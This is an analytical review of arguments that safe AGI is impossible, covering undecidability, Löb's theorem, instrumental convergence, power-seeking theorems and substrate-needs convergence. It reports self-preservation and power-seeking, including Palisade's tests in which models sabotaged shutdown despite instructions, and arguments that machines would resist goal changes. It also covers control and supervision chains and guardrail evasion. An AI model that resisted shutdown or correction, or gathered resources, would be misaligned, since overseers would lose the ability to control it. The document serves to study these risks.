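Gumbau Mezquita combines these results into a trilemma. A checker is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system, *complete* if it certifies every safe one, and *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. No checker can have all three properties for the kinds of system and safety requirement the preprint considers. For a single finite machine, the result depends on P ≠ PSPACE, a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The result also concerns the worst case, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that some safety requirements are easier to check.

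A careful builder can give up completeness, the requirement that a checker approve every safe design. A checker that approves only machines with short, verifiable proofs of safety is sound and tractable. Many safe designs would go unused, which may be a serious commercial loss but harms nobody.

### Whether safety survives the next change

For the dynamic case, let Φ be a rule that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The preprint proves that, for certain rules Φ, no algorithm can tell for every x whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). If Φ turns programs that behave alike into programs that behave alike, then whether a program keeps its safety status depends only on its behaviour. Some programs keep their status and others don't, so this property is undecidable by Rice's theorem.

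Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can take a program *known* to be safe and decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, as the preprint's own example shows. There, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ changes it so that it returns an answer only for the input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so an algorithm that always outputs "no" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the original program was safe.

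A weaker version of the conclusion is true. For some ways an AI can change, no algorithm can always determine whether it will remain harmless. Suppose a robot has separate instructions for each day and deletes the old ones every night. Today it stands still. Tomorrow it will run a program P and open the floodgates if P finishes. Today's version is plainly harmless, but no algorithm can determine for every P whether tomorrow's version will be.

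The tank is a counterexample to the preprint's claim that only an AI that has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. The AI behind the gate can rewrite itself every night, and the tank will still never overflow as long as the rewriting doesn't change the gate. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that can change itself only in a few permitted ways, but counts that restriction as a loss of generality.

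Gumbau Mezquita argues that if a second AGI supervises the first, a third supervises the second, and so on, the last AGI in the chain is always uncertified. A supervisor weaker than the AI can observe only part of its behaviour, and the AI could change in ways that don't show up in that part. A supervisor strong enough to understand all of the AI's behaviour must itself be a self-modifying AGI, so it needs a supervisor too.

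This argument assumes that a weak supervisor can only watch what the AI does on a limited set of inputs, but a supervisor can also check a proof. The fixed program that verified the five-state result confirmed that one machine runs forever. That machine behaves chaotically for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into a loop, so watching it would have been hopeless. The preprint discusses proof-checking as a safety method and accepts that the checker can stay fast, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any adequate supervisor must be an AGI.

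Gumbau Mezquita writes in the preprint that the dynamic result "does not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe", and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question. Even if every step of the preprint were correct, it would establish only a version of the no-guarantee claim, not either of the two stronger claims.

### Accepting only changes that come with a proof

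An AI could follow a rule that it rewrites itself only when it has a formal proof that the new version is safe. A small, fixed program would check the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the program only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines. If the first version is safe and every accepted change preserves safety, all later versions are safe too. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the checker doesn't have to decide whether every program is safe. Without a valid proof, the old version keeps running.

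As Gumbau Mezquita points out, the rule makes the AI stop and wait during each check and keeps it from making safe changes whose proofs are too long. The AI would probably also have to reject most of what it learned from experience. If it finds a better way to forecast the weather, it will have evidence that the method works, but it is unlikely to have a proof that using it is harmless. Engineers could require proofs only for the parts that stand between the AI and the world, like the gate on the tank, and let the rest learn freely. How general such an AI could be depends on how many dangers gates can cover, which is unknown.

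The proof also requires a mathematical definition of "safe". For the tank, it means holding at most 100 litres. For minimal safety, the definition would have to describe the conditions in which people and other life can survive, and the proof would need a model of how the machinery affects them.

A more subtle problem arises when an AI wants to build a successor that will also rely on proofs. Suppose both reason in the same formal system F, a fixed set of axioms and rules. The successor will take any action that F proves safe. The parent can't list these actions in advance, because the successor is supposed to think of things the parent hasn't. To approve the successor, the parent would like to prove the following for every action a:

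if F proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

Löb's theorem says that, for any statement S, if F can prove "if F proves S, then S", then F can already prove S. The parent can therefore prove the line above, obvious as it looks, only for actions that it could prove safe directly. It can't prove in general that the actions its successor proves safe are safe, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does. Brcic and Yampolskiy summarise the theorem as saying that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness.

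The parent could give its successor a weaker system that F can prove sound. But each successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

A better answer is to keep the checker fixed and require every change to come with a direct proof that, until the next change, the new version will do no harm and will not alter the checker. Then no version has to prove that F is trustworthy. The people who built the first version still have to believe that F proves only true statements, but people already trust ordinary mathematics in this way.

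The drawback is that nobody can ever improve the checker. In machinery that lasts for centuries, the checker is also a physical object that wears out, and other machines will have to replace it. Whether the replacements would be faithful copies depends on engineering and on the selection pressures that Landry and Ellen describe, not on Löb's theorem.

### Building only from proven parts

In a 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Melo and three colleagues proposed building AIs only from a finite set of base models and operations that people have already proved to have the desired property. Engineers normally build a system first and then ask whether it is safe, a question that can be undecidable. Under the proposal, if A and B are safe, and the operation that joins them always turns safe models into a safe model, then the result is safe and can be used as a part in something larger. Engineers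 could make infinitely many safe AIs this way without solving the halting problem.

They would also require every system to halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a halting machine with a finite domain can still take too long to check, and that no algorithm can certify all finite machines at once. The second objection largely misses the proposal, since a builder who uses only approved parts and operations does not need to check every other machine. It would apply to an AI that could modify itself in ways nobody had approved.

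Operations that preserve safety are harder to find. Suppose the chemical plant connects three pumps to the same tank, each with its own gate of the kind described above. With only one pump connected, the tank can't overflow. But if the level is 90 litres, all three gates let their pumps run, and the tank could reach 105 litres within a minute. The engineers could fix this with a single gate for all three pumps, but only if they noticed that the pumps shared a tank. Pollution is often a similar problem, since each factory's emissions can be harmless alone but dangerous together. Landry and Ellen worry mainly about such combined effects.

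Halting also doesn't guarantee safety. The robot at the dam halts only after it opens the floodgates. A self-sufficient AGI could persist for centuries as a series of programs that each start the next and then halt on schedule, while their effects on the environment add up.

The proposal therefore shows that undecidability doesn't rule out building some provably safe systems, but not that a self-sufficient AGI is among them. Nobody has proved that a large neural network has a property as broad as minimal safety, so for now there are no suitable base models.

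### Broader impossibility claims

Some writers make stronger claims than that no algorithm can check every AI. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey assesses several of these, including Yampolskiy's own argument that humanity can't control a superior intelligence. They say it is proved only under "degenerate conditions", since it relies on paradoxical orders, such as an order to disobey. They add that the same proof would apply to controlling a human being, and even to self-control. People do control themselves well enough for many purposes, so the kind of control the proof rules out can't be necessary for safety.

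In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, claims that harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails on a chatbot. The proof adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem and uses statements of the form "no program of n bits or fewer prints this prompt". For any n, only finitely many programs are that short, so the statement is true of infinitely many harmful prompts.

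Suppose that for every n, a checker could prove the statement for some prompt. A program could then search through all possible proofs, find the first such prompt and print it. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program has a fixed length, so for large n the whole program is shorter than n bits. It would then print a prompt that no program shorter than n bits can print, which is a contradiction.

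The truths about prompts that no checker can prove are about the length of the shortest program that prints a prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks every prompt would be useless, but it would stop every harmful one. The argument therefore doesn't prove Vassilev's claim about guardrails, let alone anything about extinction.

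Two preprints by Jasper Yao go further still. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five "pillars of impossibility". One is that checking an AI's safety is coNP-complete. Problems of this type are decidable, since a computer can solve them by trying every case, but no known method is fast in the worst case. Another pillar is that safe policies have measure zero among all possible policies, so a policy picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. This doesn't show that safe policies are hard to find, because engineers don't choose AI systems at random, and people can easily pick a whole number even though whole numbers have measure zero among the real numbers.

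Yao also argues that the tolerable level of error falls to zero as AI becomes more capable. The argument uses a formula from risk analysis, F · N^α ≤ k, where N is the number of deaths in an accident, F is how often people will accept such an accident, and k and α are constants. Yao lets N grow without limit, which pushes F towards zero. But N can't exceed the world's population. At that value of N, the highest tolerable F is k/N^α, which is tiny but positive, and a sufficiently safe AI could meet it.

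Yao's conclusion is weaker than the language of impossibility suggests. It is that we can limit what AI can do, accept some risk that nobody can rule out, or invent new ways of making AI safe. If the argument had shown that extinction must follow, accepting some risk would not be an option.

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, claims that catastrophic failures are inevitable in any useful neural network that can approximate every continuous function. "Catastrophe" here is a technical term for a large change in output after a small change in input. The gate on the tank has one at 90 litres, where a slight rise in the level can switch the pump from fully on to fully off. This sudden change stops the tank from overflowing.

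The proof has other gaps. A network that can approximate a badly behaved function may still compute a well-behaved one after training. The proof also cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney to show that catastrophes are dense, meaning that one lies arbitrarily close to every input. But for typical smooth maps of a plane, Whitney's theorem describes folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, neither of which is dense.

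Neither Yao's two preprints nor Vassilev's manuscript names a journal, so there is no sign that any of the three has been peer reviewed. They establish at most the no-guarantee claim, and neither Yao nor Vassilev suggests giving up on safety. Vassilev recommends that companies keep searching for harmful prompts and updating their guardrails. Yao concludes in the second preprint that researchers should stop pursuing perfect control and work out how to operate AI safely without it.

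## Instrumental convergence: whether almost any goal threatens life

An AGI that nobody can certify as safe might still be safe. Arguing that it probably isn't requires a claim about how such machines tend to behave. The best-known argument is that machines with very different goals would have reason to seek the same things, such as survival and resources, and that a powerful machine seeking them would take what people need to live.

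The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Omohundro's example was a robot built to play chess. He thought that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things, without being programmed to, because they would help it win at chess.

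### From a goal to a catastrophe

A *final* goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental* goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Suppose a machine's only final goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible, another of Bostrom's examples. The argument then runs as follows:

1. **Any goal is possible.** Intelligence doesn't bring good values with it, so a very capable machine could have almost any final goal, including this one. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
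2. **Survival helps.** If people switch the machine off, it will calculate no more digits, so it has a reason to stop them.
3. **Keeping the goal helps.** If engineers change the goal to composing music, the machine will calculate fewer digits, so it has a reason to stop them from doing that too.
4. **Resources help.** More chips and more electricity mean more digits.
5. **The machine never has enough.** π has no last digit, so more resources are always useful.
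6. **People are in the way.** They use land, energy and materials that the machine could use, and they might switch it off. If it is strong enough to overcome them, it has a reason to do so.

Instrumental convergence covers only the claims about survival, goals and resources. The prediction of disaster also depends on the rest of the argument, and critics have disputed nearly every part of it.

Bostrom argues that a limited goal might not avoid the problem, because a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be completely sure it had counted correctly and might use more and more resources to check. His argument assumes that checking doesn't get in the way of anything the machine is designed to achieve. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines a machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, and building up an arsenal first would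 delay the milk.

The claim about keeping goals is also disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If the machine loses the goal of calculating digits of π and takes up music, it isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. That seems right after the change. But a machine that plans ahead would consider the change while it still wanted digits, and could predict that the change would lead to fewer of them. Whether a machine could keep its goals through centuries of modification is a separate question about control.

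### Why most random goals favour staying on

Some AI researchers think the argument projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues answered this objection with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They modeled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and always acts to get as much reward as possible. The rewards represent its goal, and shutdown is a state it can never leave.

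Suppose a machine must choose one of four outcomes, which will then last forever. It can shut down, run a library, tend a forest, or cover a continent with solar panels. It can reach any of them without penalty, and its goal depends only on the long run. Since we know nothing else about its goal, we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same distribution, say a random number between 0 and 1. The machine then chooses the outcome with the highest reward.

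Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the machine shuts down with probability 1/4 and avoids shutdown with probability 3/4. If there are N alternatives to shutdown, the probability of avoiding it is

N/(N + 1).

This is 10/11 for ten alternatives and over 99.9% for a thousand.

The theorem also holds when the rewards aren't independent. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only six of them, and staying on is best in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count in this way when they write that "most" goals favour something. They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, where most ways of scoring make it best to avoid dying immediately, though few of them resemble the real score.

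Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a machine that has shut down has a power of 1/2 by their measure, because that is the average reward of a single outcome. A machine that can choose the better of two outcomes and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random numbers. Keeping options open therefore usually increases a machine's power.

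The four-outcome case also shows that the theorem doesn't establish that harm is likely. Shutdown is as likely to be the machine's favourite as any other single outcome, and the chance of avoiding it is 3/4 only because we count the other three together. Two of those three are harmless, and the chance that the machine covers a continent with solar panels is 1/4. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

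Designers also don't choose goals at random. If they give shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0, an optimal machine shuts down, however many alternatives it has. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward the wrong kind of power-seeking.

Real AI systems are also not optimal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect the system towards different outcomes. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on, and how far they do that is an empirical question.

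### Useful to have, but not worth pursuing

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* separates two claims that Bostrom treats as one. The first is that resources would be useful to an AI, and the second is that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them. Only the second lets us predict what the AI will do. Gallow's example is that being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most people don't try to become one because they don't think it's worth the time and the risk of failure.

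One reply is that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about what the machine wants. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of such assumptions. I don't think Gallow's answer fully works, because greater intelligence reduces the chance of failure whatever the machine wants. But the answer does show that a machine's abilities alone don't determine what it will find worth doing.

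Gallow then asks what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow finds three biases: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its current desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. There is no bias towards survival or resources as such.

The four-outcome case shows how this can be true without contradicting Turner and colleagues. Suppose that, if the machine stays on, it gets the library, the forest or the solar panels at random. Staying on is then worth the average of three random rewards, which is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it. The machine now avoids shutdown with probability 1/2 instead of 3/4. Staying on was favoured before because the machine could choose among the three outcomes, and survival matters only when it brings such choices.

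### How far power can predict behaviour

Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, arguing that survival usually brings choices. Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. A destroyed machine can bring about only one set of probabilities. If it could have produced the same probabilities by staying on and doing nothing, survival takes no options away. If survival also adds at least one option, a machine with random goals is more likely to choose survival than destruction.

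Tarsney also proves a stronger result. If a choice expands a machine's options in every direction, a machine with almost any goal will prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Gaining an all-purpose resource, such as money or computing power, might come close to expanding options this way.

But most real choices open up some options and close off others, and then it may be impossible to say which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and a machine must choose between two abilities. The ability to *block* lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. The ability to *boost* lets it raise any one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6. The better choice depends on the machine's goal:

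| The machine's goal | Value of blocking | Value of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome (worth 0; the rest are worth 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Reach one wonderful outcome (worth 1; the rest are worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Nobody can predict which ability a random machine will choose without knowing which type of goal is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem.

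The prediction is more reliable if a machine has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. A machine with almost any goal would have reason to seek such power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or would lose too much in the attempt. If many agents of similar strength keep each other in check, seeking power is riskier and the thesis is much less predictive. An AGI that no longer needed people to run its power stations would be closer to near-absolute power than today's systems are, so the thesis may become more relevant as machines approach self-sufficiency.

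Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### How much power a machine would seek

Even a machine that seeks power might not seek enough to destroy humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that predictions of catastrophe need the much stronger claim that it would. He gives the example that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without always destroying their rivals, perhaps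 because they care at least a little about the people living in them.

A supporter of the thesis can correctly reply that the machine in Bostrom's example cares only about π. But then the danger comes from the assumption that it has no other values, and instrumental convergence doesn't show that real machines will be like this.

Thorstad also objects to the way Turner and colleagues count goals. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states in which the machine does harmless things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, the four-outcome case becomes one with 103 outcomes, and the machine's favourite is in Dreamland with probability 100/103, or about 97%. The same reasoning that predicted machines would avoid shutdown now predicts that they will almost always choose Dreamland.

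One could reply that a clever machine would see little difference between counting 50 sheep and counting 51, so Dreamland should count as roughly one outcome. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. If we can't treat every state in Dreamland as a separate outcome with its own random reward, we need a reason to do so for the states outside it. There may be one, since people build machines to affect the outside world, and the machines' goals will probably distinguish between more things there than in Dreamland. But this is a claim about what people build, which isn't part of the theorem.

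Thorstad's last objection to the theorem is that whether a person or machine will choose a bad option depends on how they acquired their values, and the number of bad options is little guide. Someone who sees an old lady waiting to cross the road could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning that person's values among these four options would favour a crime. It doesn't follow that a decent person was lucky to turn out decent, or would be luckier still if the list of crimes were longer.

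Thorstad is fairly optimistic here. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gave everybody tumours to test treatments. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such models understand what people mean by an instruction, but weaker evidence about how they will act, since someone can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. Tests in which models take actions are more informative about their behaviour than their answers to hypothetical questions.

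### An AI that avoids stronger successors

If people can't control a machine more powerful than themselves, a machine might also be unable to control one more powerful than itself. The economics working paper *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses this idea to argue that some AIs would choose not to become powerful.

Gans starts with a "jungle" economy, in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts out weak but can use resources to become stronger. If each increase in strength always brings in more resources than it uses up, the AI will keep getting stronger until it owns everything, so up to this point the model matches the standard fear.

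Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. Suppose the paperclip AI has some steel. If it switches on a power specialist, the specialist will become stronger, take the steel and use it to gain still more power, so the paperclip AI will make no paperclips. It does better to leave the specialist off and use the steel itself. It can still switch on a research AI that looks for better ways to make paperclips, because the research AI has no means of taking the steel.

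Gans discusses two ways this could fail. First, the paperclip AI might be better than people at giving its successor the right goal, and so create a specialist that hands over the power it gathers. Gans doubts this, because the specialist could never be sure that it had enough power and might keep gathering more. Second, an AI might be able to improve itself without creating a separate agent, and keep its original goal. Gans leaves this open and concedes that the danger returns if it is possible. It seems quite likely, at least for simple improvements, since a program that rents more computers becomes more capable without creating a separate agent.

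If the impossibility claim is right and nobody can align a more powerful machine, an AI that understands this has a good reason not to build one. If alignment is possible, the AI has less reason to hold back, but people also have a better chance of aligning it in the first place. Either case is only a little reassuring. An AI might wrongly believe it could control its successor, or build one anyway because a competitor was about to. Even an AI that held back wouldn't prevent the gradual selection among machine parts that worries Landry and Ellen, because that selection doesn't depend on any machine deciding to seek power.

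### Shutdown tests

In 2025, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether language models would let people shut them down. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, it received a warning that asking for another problem would shut down the computer. Palisade also instructed it to allow the shutdown.

In results that Palisade released in May, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite an instruction to allow it, and codex-mini did so in 12 of 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro never did so when given that instruction, but it sabotaged the shutdown in 9 of 100 runs when Palisade removed it.

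Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about their instructions. Palisade had told the models to finish the problems, but also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini's written reasoning and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they added a clear statement that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, Gemini stopped resisting, and so did o3 and another OpenAI model, o4-mini.

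Palisade then tested more models and more wordings. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025) reports that some models still interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs when explicitly instructed not to. The results depended heavily on how the instruction was worded and where it appeared. Models were also more likely to resist when told that they would never run again after the shutdown.

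Ambiguity therefore explains some of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. The cases it explains are still relevant to instrumental convergence, because the argument does not assume that machines fear death. A model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what Omohundro predicted of the chess robot, on a tiny scale. But if one extra sentence can stop a model from resisting, then having a goal does not inevitably lead to resistance. The tests were also short and artificial, and the models had no way to survive without human help.

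### Risk by default and impossibility

Instrumental convergence is a good reason not to build a very powerful agent whose goals people don't understand. If its goals were close to random, it would probably prefer to stay switched on, and it might well take resources that people need. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. The objections above mostly concern how likely such an outcome is, and they don't make it safe to ignore.

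The impossibility claim needs much more, because it covers every persistent AGI. The fraction N/(N + 1) approaches one as N grows but never reaches it, and it describes machines with random goals. It places no lower limit on the risk from the best machine a careful designer could build, so it doesn't establish the uncontainability claim either.

A counterexample to the impossibility claim would have to keep running and leave the Earth habitable, so a machine that prefers to shut down wouldn't qualify. Suppose an AGI's final goal were to keep the air, water and temperature within the range that people and other living things can survive. It would still have reasons to avoid shutdown, protect its goal and gather resources, but those reasons would favour minimal safety. It would want resources to keep the Earth habitable, so gathering them in a way that poisoned the atmosphere would defeat its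 purpose. Instrumental convergence therefore makes good goals more durable as well as bad ones. But if the designers got the goal slightly wrong, the machine would also resist their attempts to correct it.

To prove impossibility from instrumental convergence, someone would have to show either that no method can give an AGI a goal like this and keep it in place, or that the goal makes no difference in the long run because something else determines what the machinery does to its surroundings. Reward mistakes and the difficulty of reading a machine's goals make it hard to instill and preserve such a goal, but nobody has shown that they make it impossible. Landry and Ellen argue the second, claiming that selection among the machinery's parts would eventually override whatever goal it started with.

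## Substrate-needs convergence: the argument step by step

In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo sets out in nine steps why selection among an AGI's parts would override its original goals and end life on Earth:

| Step | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and influence its surroundings | Empirical, widely accepted |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that it can't foresee | Self-modification is part of the definition of AGI; the unforeseen effects are empirical |
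| 3 | Some new or altered parts will favour growth more than the AGI intended | Empirical, disputed |
| 4 | Selection favours those parts over parts that serve the original goals | True by definition, if nothing interferes |
| 5 | Holding off this selection takes more control than any system can have | Disputed |
| 6 | Goals and parts that serve the parts' own needs gradually replace the others | Follows from steps 3 to 5, if useful variants keep appearing |
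| 7 | Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible conditions | Empirical, disputed |
| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over life | Empirical, disputed |
| 9 | The AGI spreads and eventually destroys all biological life | Conclusion |

### What each step adds

Few people would dispute the first two steps, since sensors are noisy and every model leaves something out. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, Landry argues that every stage of control, from detecting effects to correcting them, has limits no engineer can remove, and that failure at any one stage is enough to make the AI unsafe.

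Ellen adds in *The Control Problem* that the gaps at each step of control compound. Suppose, using invented figures, that an AGI detects 95% of its harmful effects, models 95% of those correctly, and does equally well at simulating, comparing and correcting. It then corrects only about 77% of the harmful effects (0.95⁵). However, it might catch many of the others on a later pass, so incomplete control doesn't by itself mean that harm builds up.

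Step 3 of Landry and Ellen's argument requires some unforeseen changes to make a part last longer, or to make the machinery produce more of it. Most faults just break things. A pump with a bad seal leaks and stops, and nobody builds more pumps like it. Petillo suggests that the required changes could arise when a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the AGI learns new code, a factory assembles hardware slightly differently, or existing parts connect in a new way. With billions of parts changing over centuries, some changes of this kind seem likely. But the impossibility claim requires them to happen in every AGI, including one whose designers tried to prevent them.

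Step 4 is nearly a tautology. If "favouring growth" means leaving more copies, parts that do so will become more common unless something stops them. Petillo adds that the pressure never stops, since a part that serves growth completely has an advantage over one that serves it partly. At first, new goals might only supplement the old ones, but they would become increasingly likely to replace them.

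For step 8, Ellen compares machines with people at three kinds of work. Electric motors outperform muscles, and chips don't need oxygen. Computers copy and share code far faster than people can teach each other. Machines need more resources than living things to start reproducing, but people are supplying those resources now, and Ellen expects machine production to expand much faster once it no longer needs people. Ellen concedes that brains use much less energy than present chips to process information. Living things can also reproduce without mines or chip factories, an advantage Ellen doesn't discuss here.

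The conclusion needs all of these premises. If unforeseen changes never favoured growth, they would only cause breakdowns. If the AGI had enough control, it could remove the parts that were spreading. If machines and living things could thrive in the same conditions, the growth of machinery might be harmless. If machines had no advantage over living things, life could avoid being displaced.

Readers of Petillo's essay saw step 5, on control, as the main crux. One argued that the rest of the argument fails unless an AGI would lose control of its own systems, and someone conceded the point in a reply. If someone gives steps 3, 5, 7 and 8 an 80% chance each and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. That would be a very good reason not to build an AGI, but it would fall far short of proving that alignment is impossible.

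Petillo also considers whether the machinery might stop before it consumed the last pockets of life, and puts the burden on sceptics to explain why it would. But Landry and Ellen claim that no AGI can leave the Earth habitable, so the burden is on them to show that no AGI would stop in time.

### A controller that spreads by accident

This could happen without any part wanting to spread. Suppose an AGI runs 10,000 computer halls. Each has a controller, a small circuit board that runs the hall's cooling and dehumidifying equipment. The boards wear out, so a maintenance system replaces them all once a year. To limit breakdowns, it loads each new board with settings from a hall that has had few.

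In 100 of the halls, faulty humidity readings have taught the controllers to dry the air more than their designers intended. Dry air slows corrosion, so equipment in those halls lasts longer. As a result, the maintenance system copies each dry setting 10% more often than each ordinary one. The ratio of dry halls to ordinary halls starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each year, so after t years it is

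1.1^t / 99.

Half the halls have the dry setting after about 48 years, and 99% have it after about 96.

The dry setting spreads only because its effects on the surroundings lead the maintenance system to copy it. The controllers have no plan or motive and can't represent themselves or their copies, and the AGI's goals haven't changed.

The AGI could stop this quite easily if it noticed. If inspectors reset one in eleven of the dry settings to the original each year, that cancels the advantage, since 1.1 × 10/11 = 1. If they reset more, the dry setting dies out. Control therefore doesn't have to be perfect to counteract selection. Step 5 is the claim that no system can have enough control across all of an AGI's parts and all their effects.

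Dry halls don't hurt anybody, so the example threatens life only when the later steps are added. Ellen expects selection to reach outside the halls because a self-sufficient AGI has to make its own spare parts, and so must also maintain suitable conditions in mines, chemical plants and chip factories. Any part whose side effects make those places better at producing parts like it will tend to become more common. If the machinery covered much of the land, and if dry, hot or toxic conditions helped it produce more parts, selection could favour those conditions outdoors.

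### Selection without a planner

*The Control Problem* describes instrumental convergence as the result of optimisation inside the machine, for goals that the machine represents. For example, an AGI might build chip factories because more chips would help it calculate digits of π. Substrate-needs convergence comes from selection outside the machine, for needs that it may not represent, as with the drier air in the computer halls, which nobody chose.

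Ellen objects when critics describe the needs of machine parts as "incentives". Small dinosaurs had hair-like growths on their front legs that later became feathers because animals with slightly more useful growths left more offspring, not because any dinosaur had an incentive to grow feathers.

This is how Landry and Ellen would answer the example of an AGI whose final goal is to keep the Earth habitable. Its planning would favour minimal safety, but its parts could still change in ways that did not favour it. The shutdown tests on language models also provide little evidence about this argument, because they show what a model does during a task. Testing for selection would mean tracking which parts became more common over many rounds of replacement.

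If an AGI wanted people to survive, its planning could work against selection. One of Petillo's readers suggested that such an AGI would discover the argument itself and shut down before it did any harm. A reply in the thread said that an AGI still in a laboratory might only have to persuade its operators that building it was a bad idea. If the AGI were already running equipment all over the world, the reply continued, shutting down could make matters worse, because the parts hardest to switch off would be the ones that survived.

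Such a shutdown wouldn't refute the convergence claim, but it would mean people could build an AGI and survive even if the claim were true. Ellen doesn't think anyone can rely on this, because the machinery might already have changed too much to carry out the shutdown.

### Toxoplasma and co-option

A new variant can take over an ability that already exists instead of developing it from scratch, which biologists call co-option. Ellen's main example is toxoplasma, a single-celled parasite that reproduces in cats. When a rat swallows the parasite, it moves to the rat's brain and changes the nerve cells there. The rat loses its fear of the smell of cat urine and approaches it instead. When a cat eats the rat, the parasite reaches its next host. Toxoplasma can't find its own way to a cat, so it exploits the navigation of a much more capable animal.

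Ellen concludes that intelligence doesn't protect a system from tiny invaders, and adds that toxoplasma infects about 30% of people. An AGI would also contain much working code for new variants to use, whereas the first living things had to start from nothing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* makes a similar comparison with bacteria, which can become resistant to antibiotics by copying genes that other lineages have evolved. It reports a suggestion that a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, and then find code for them. That would involve planning, though, so it isn't blind selection.

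Ellen admits that the toxoplasma analogy has "one crucial flaw". Toxoplasma gets rats killed, so selection favours rats that resist it. But a variant that takes over some function of an AGI may do the AGI no harm, and may even help its other parts spread. Selection would then not favour a defence. In Ellen's view, the real parasites are the people who restrict the machinery's growth for their own benefit, and their safety controls are like a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria. Ellen expects selection to remove these controls.

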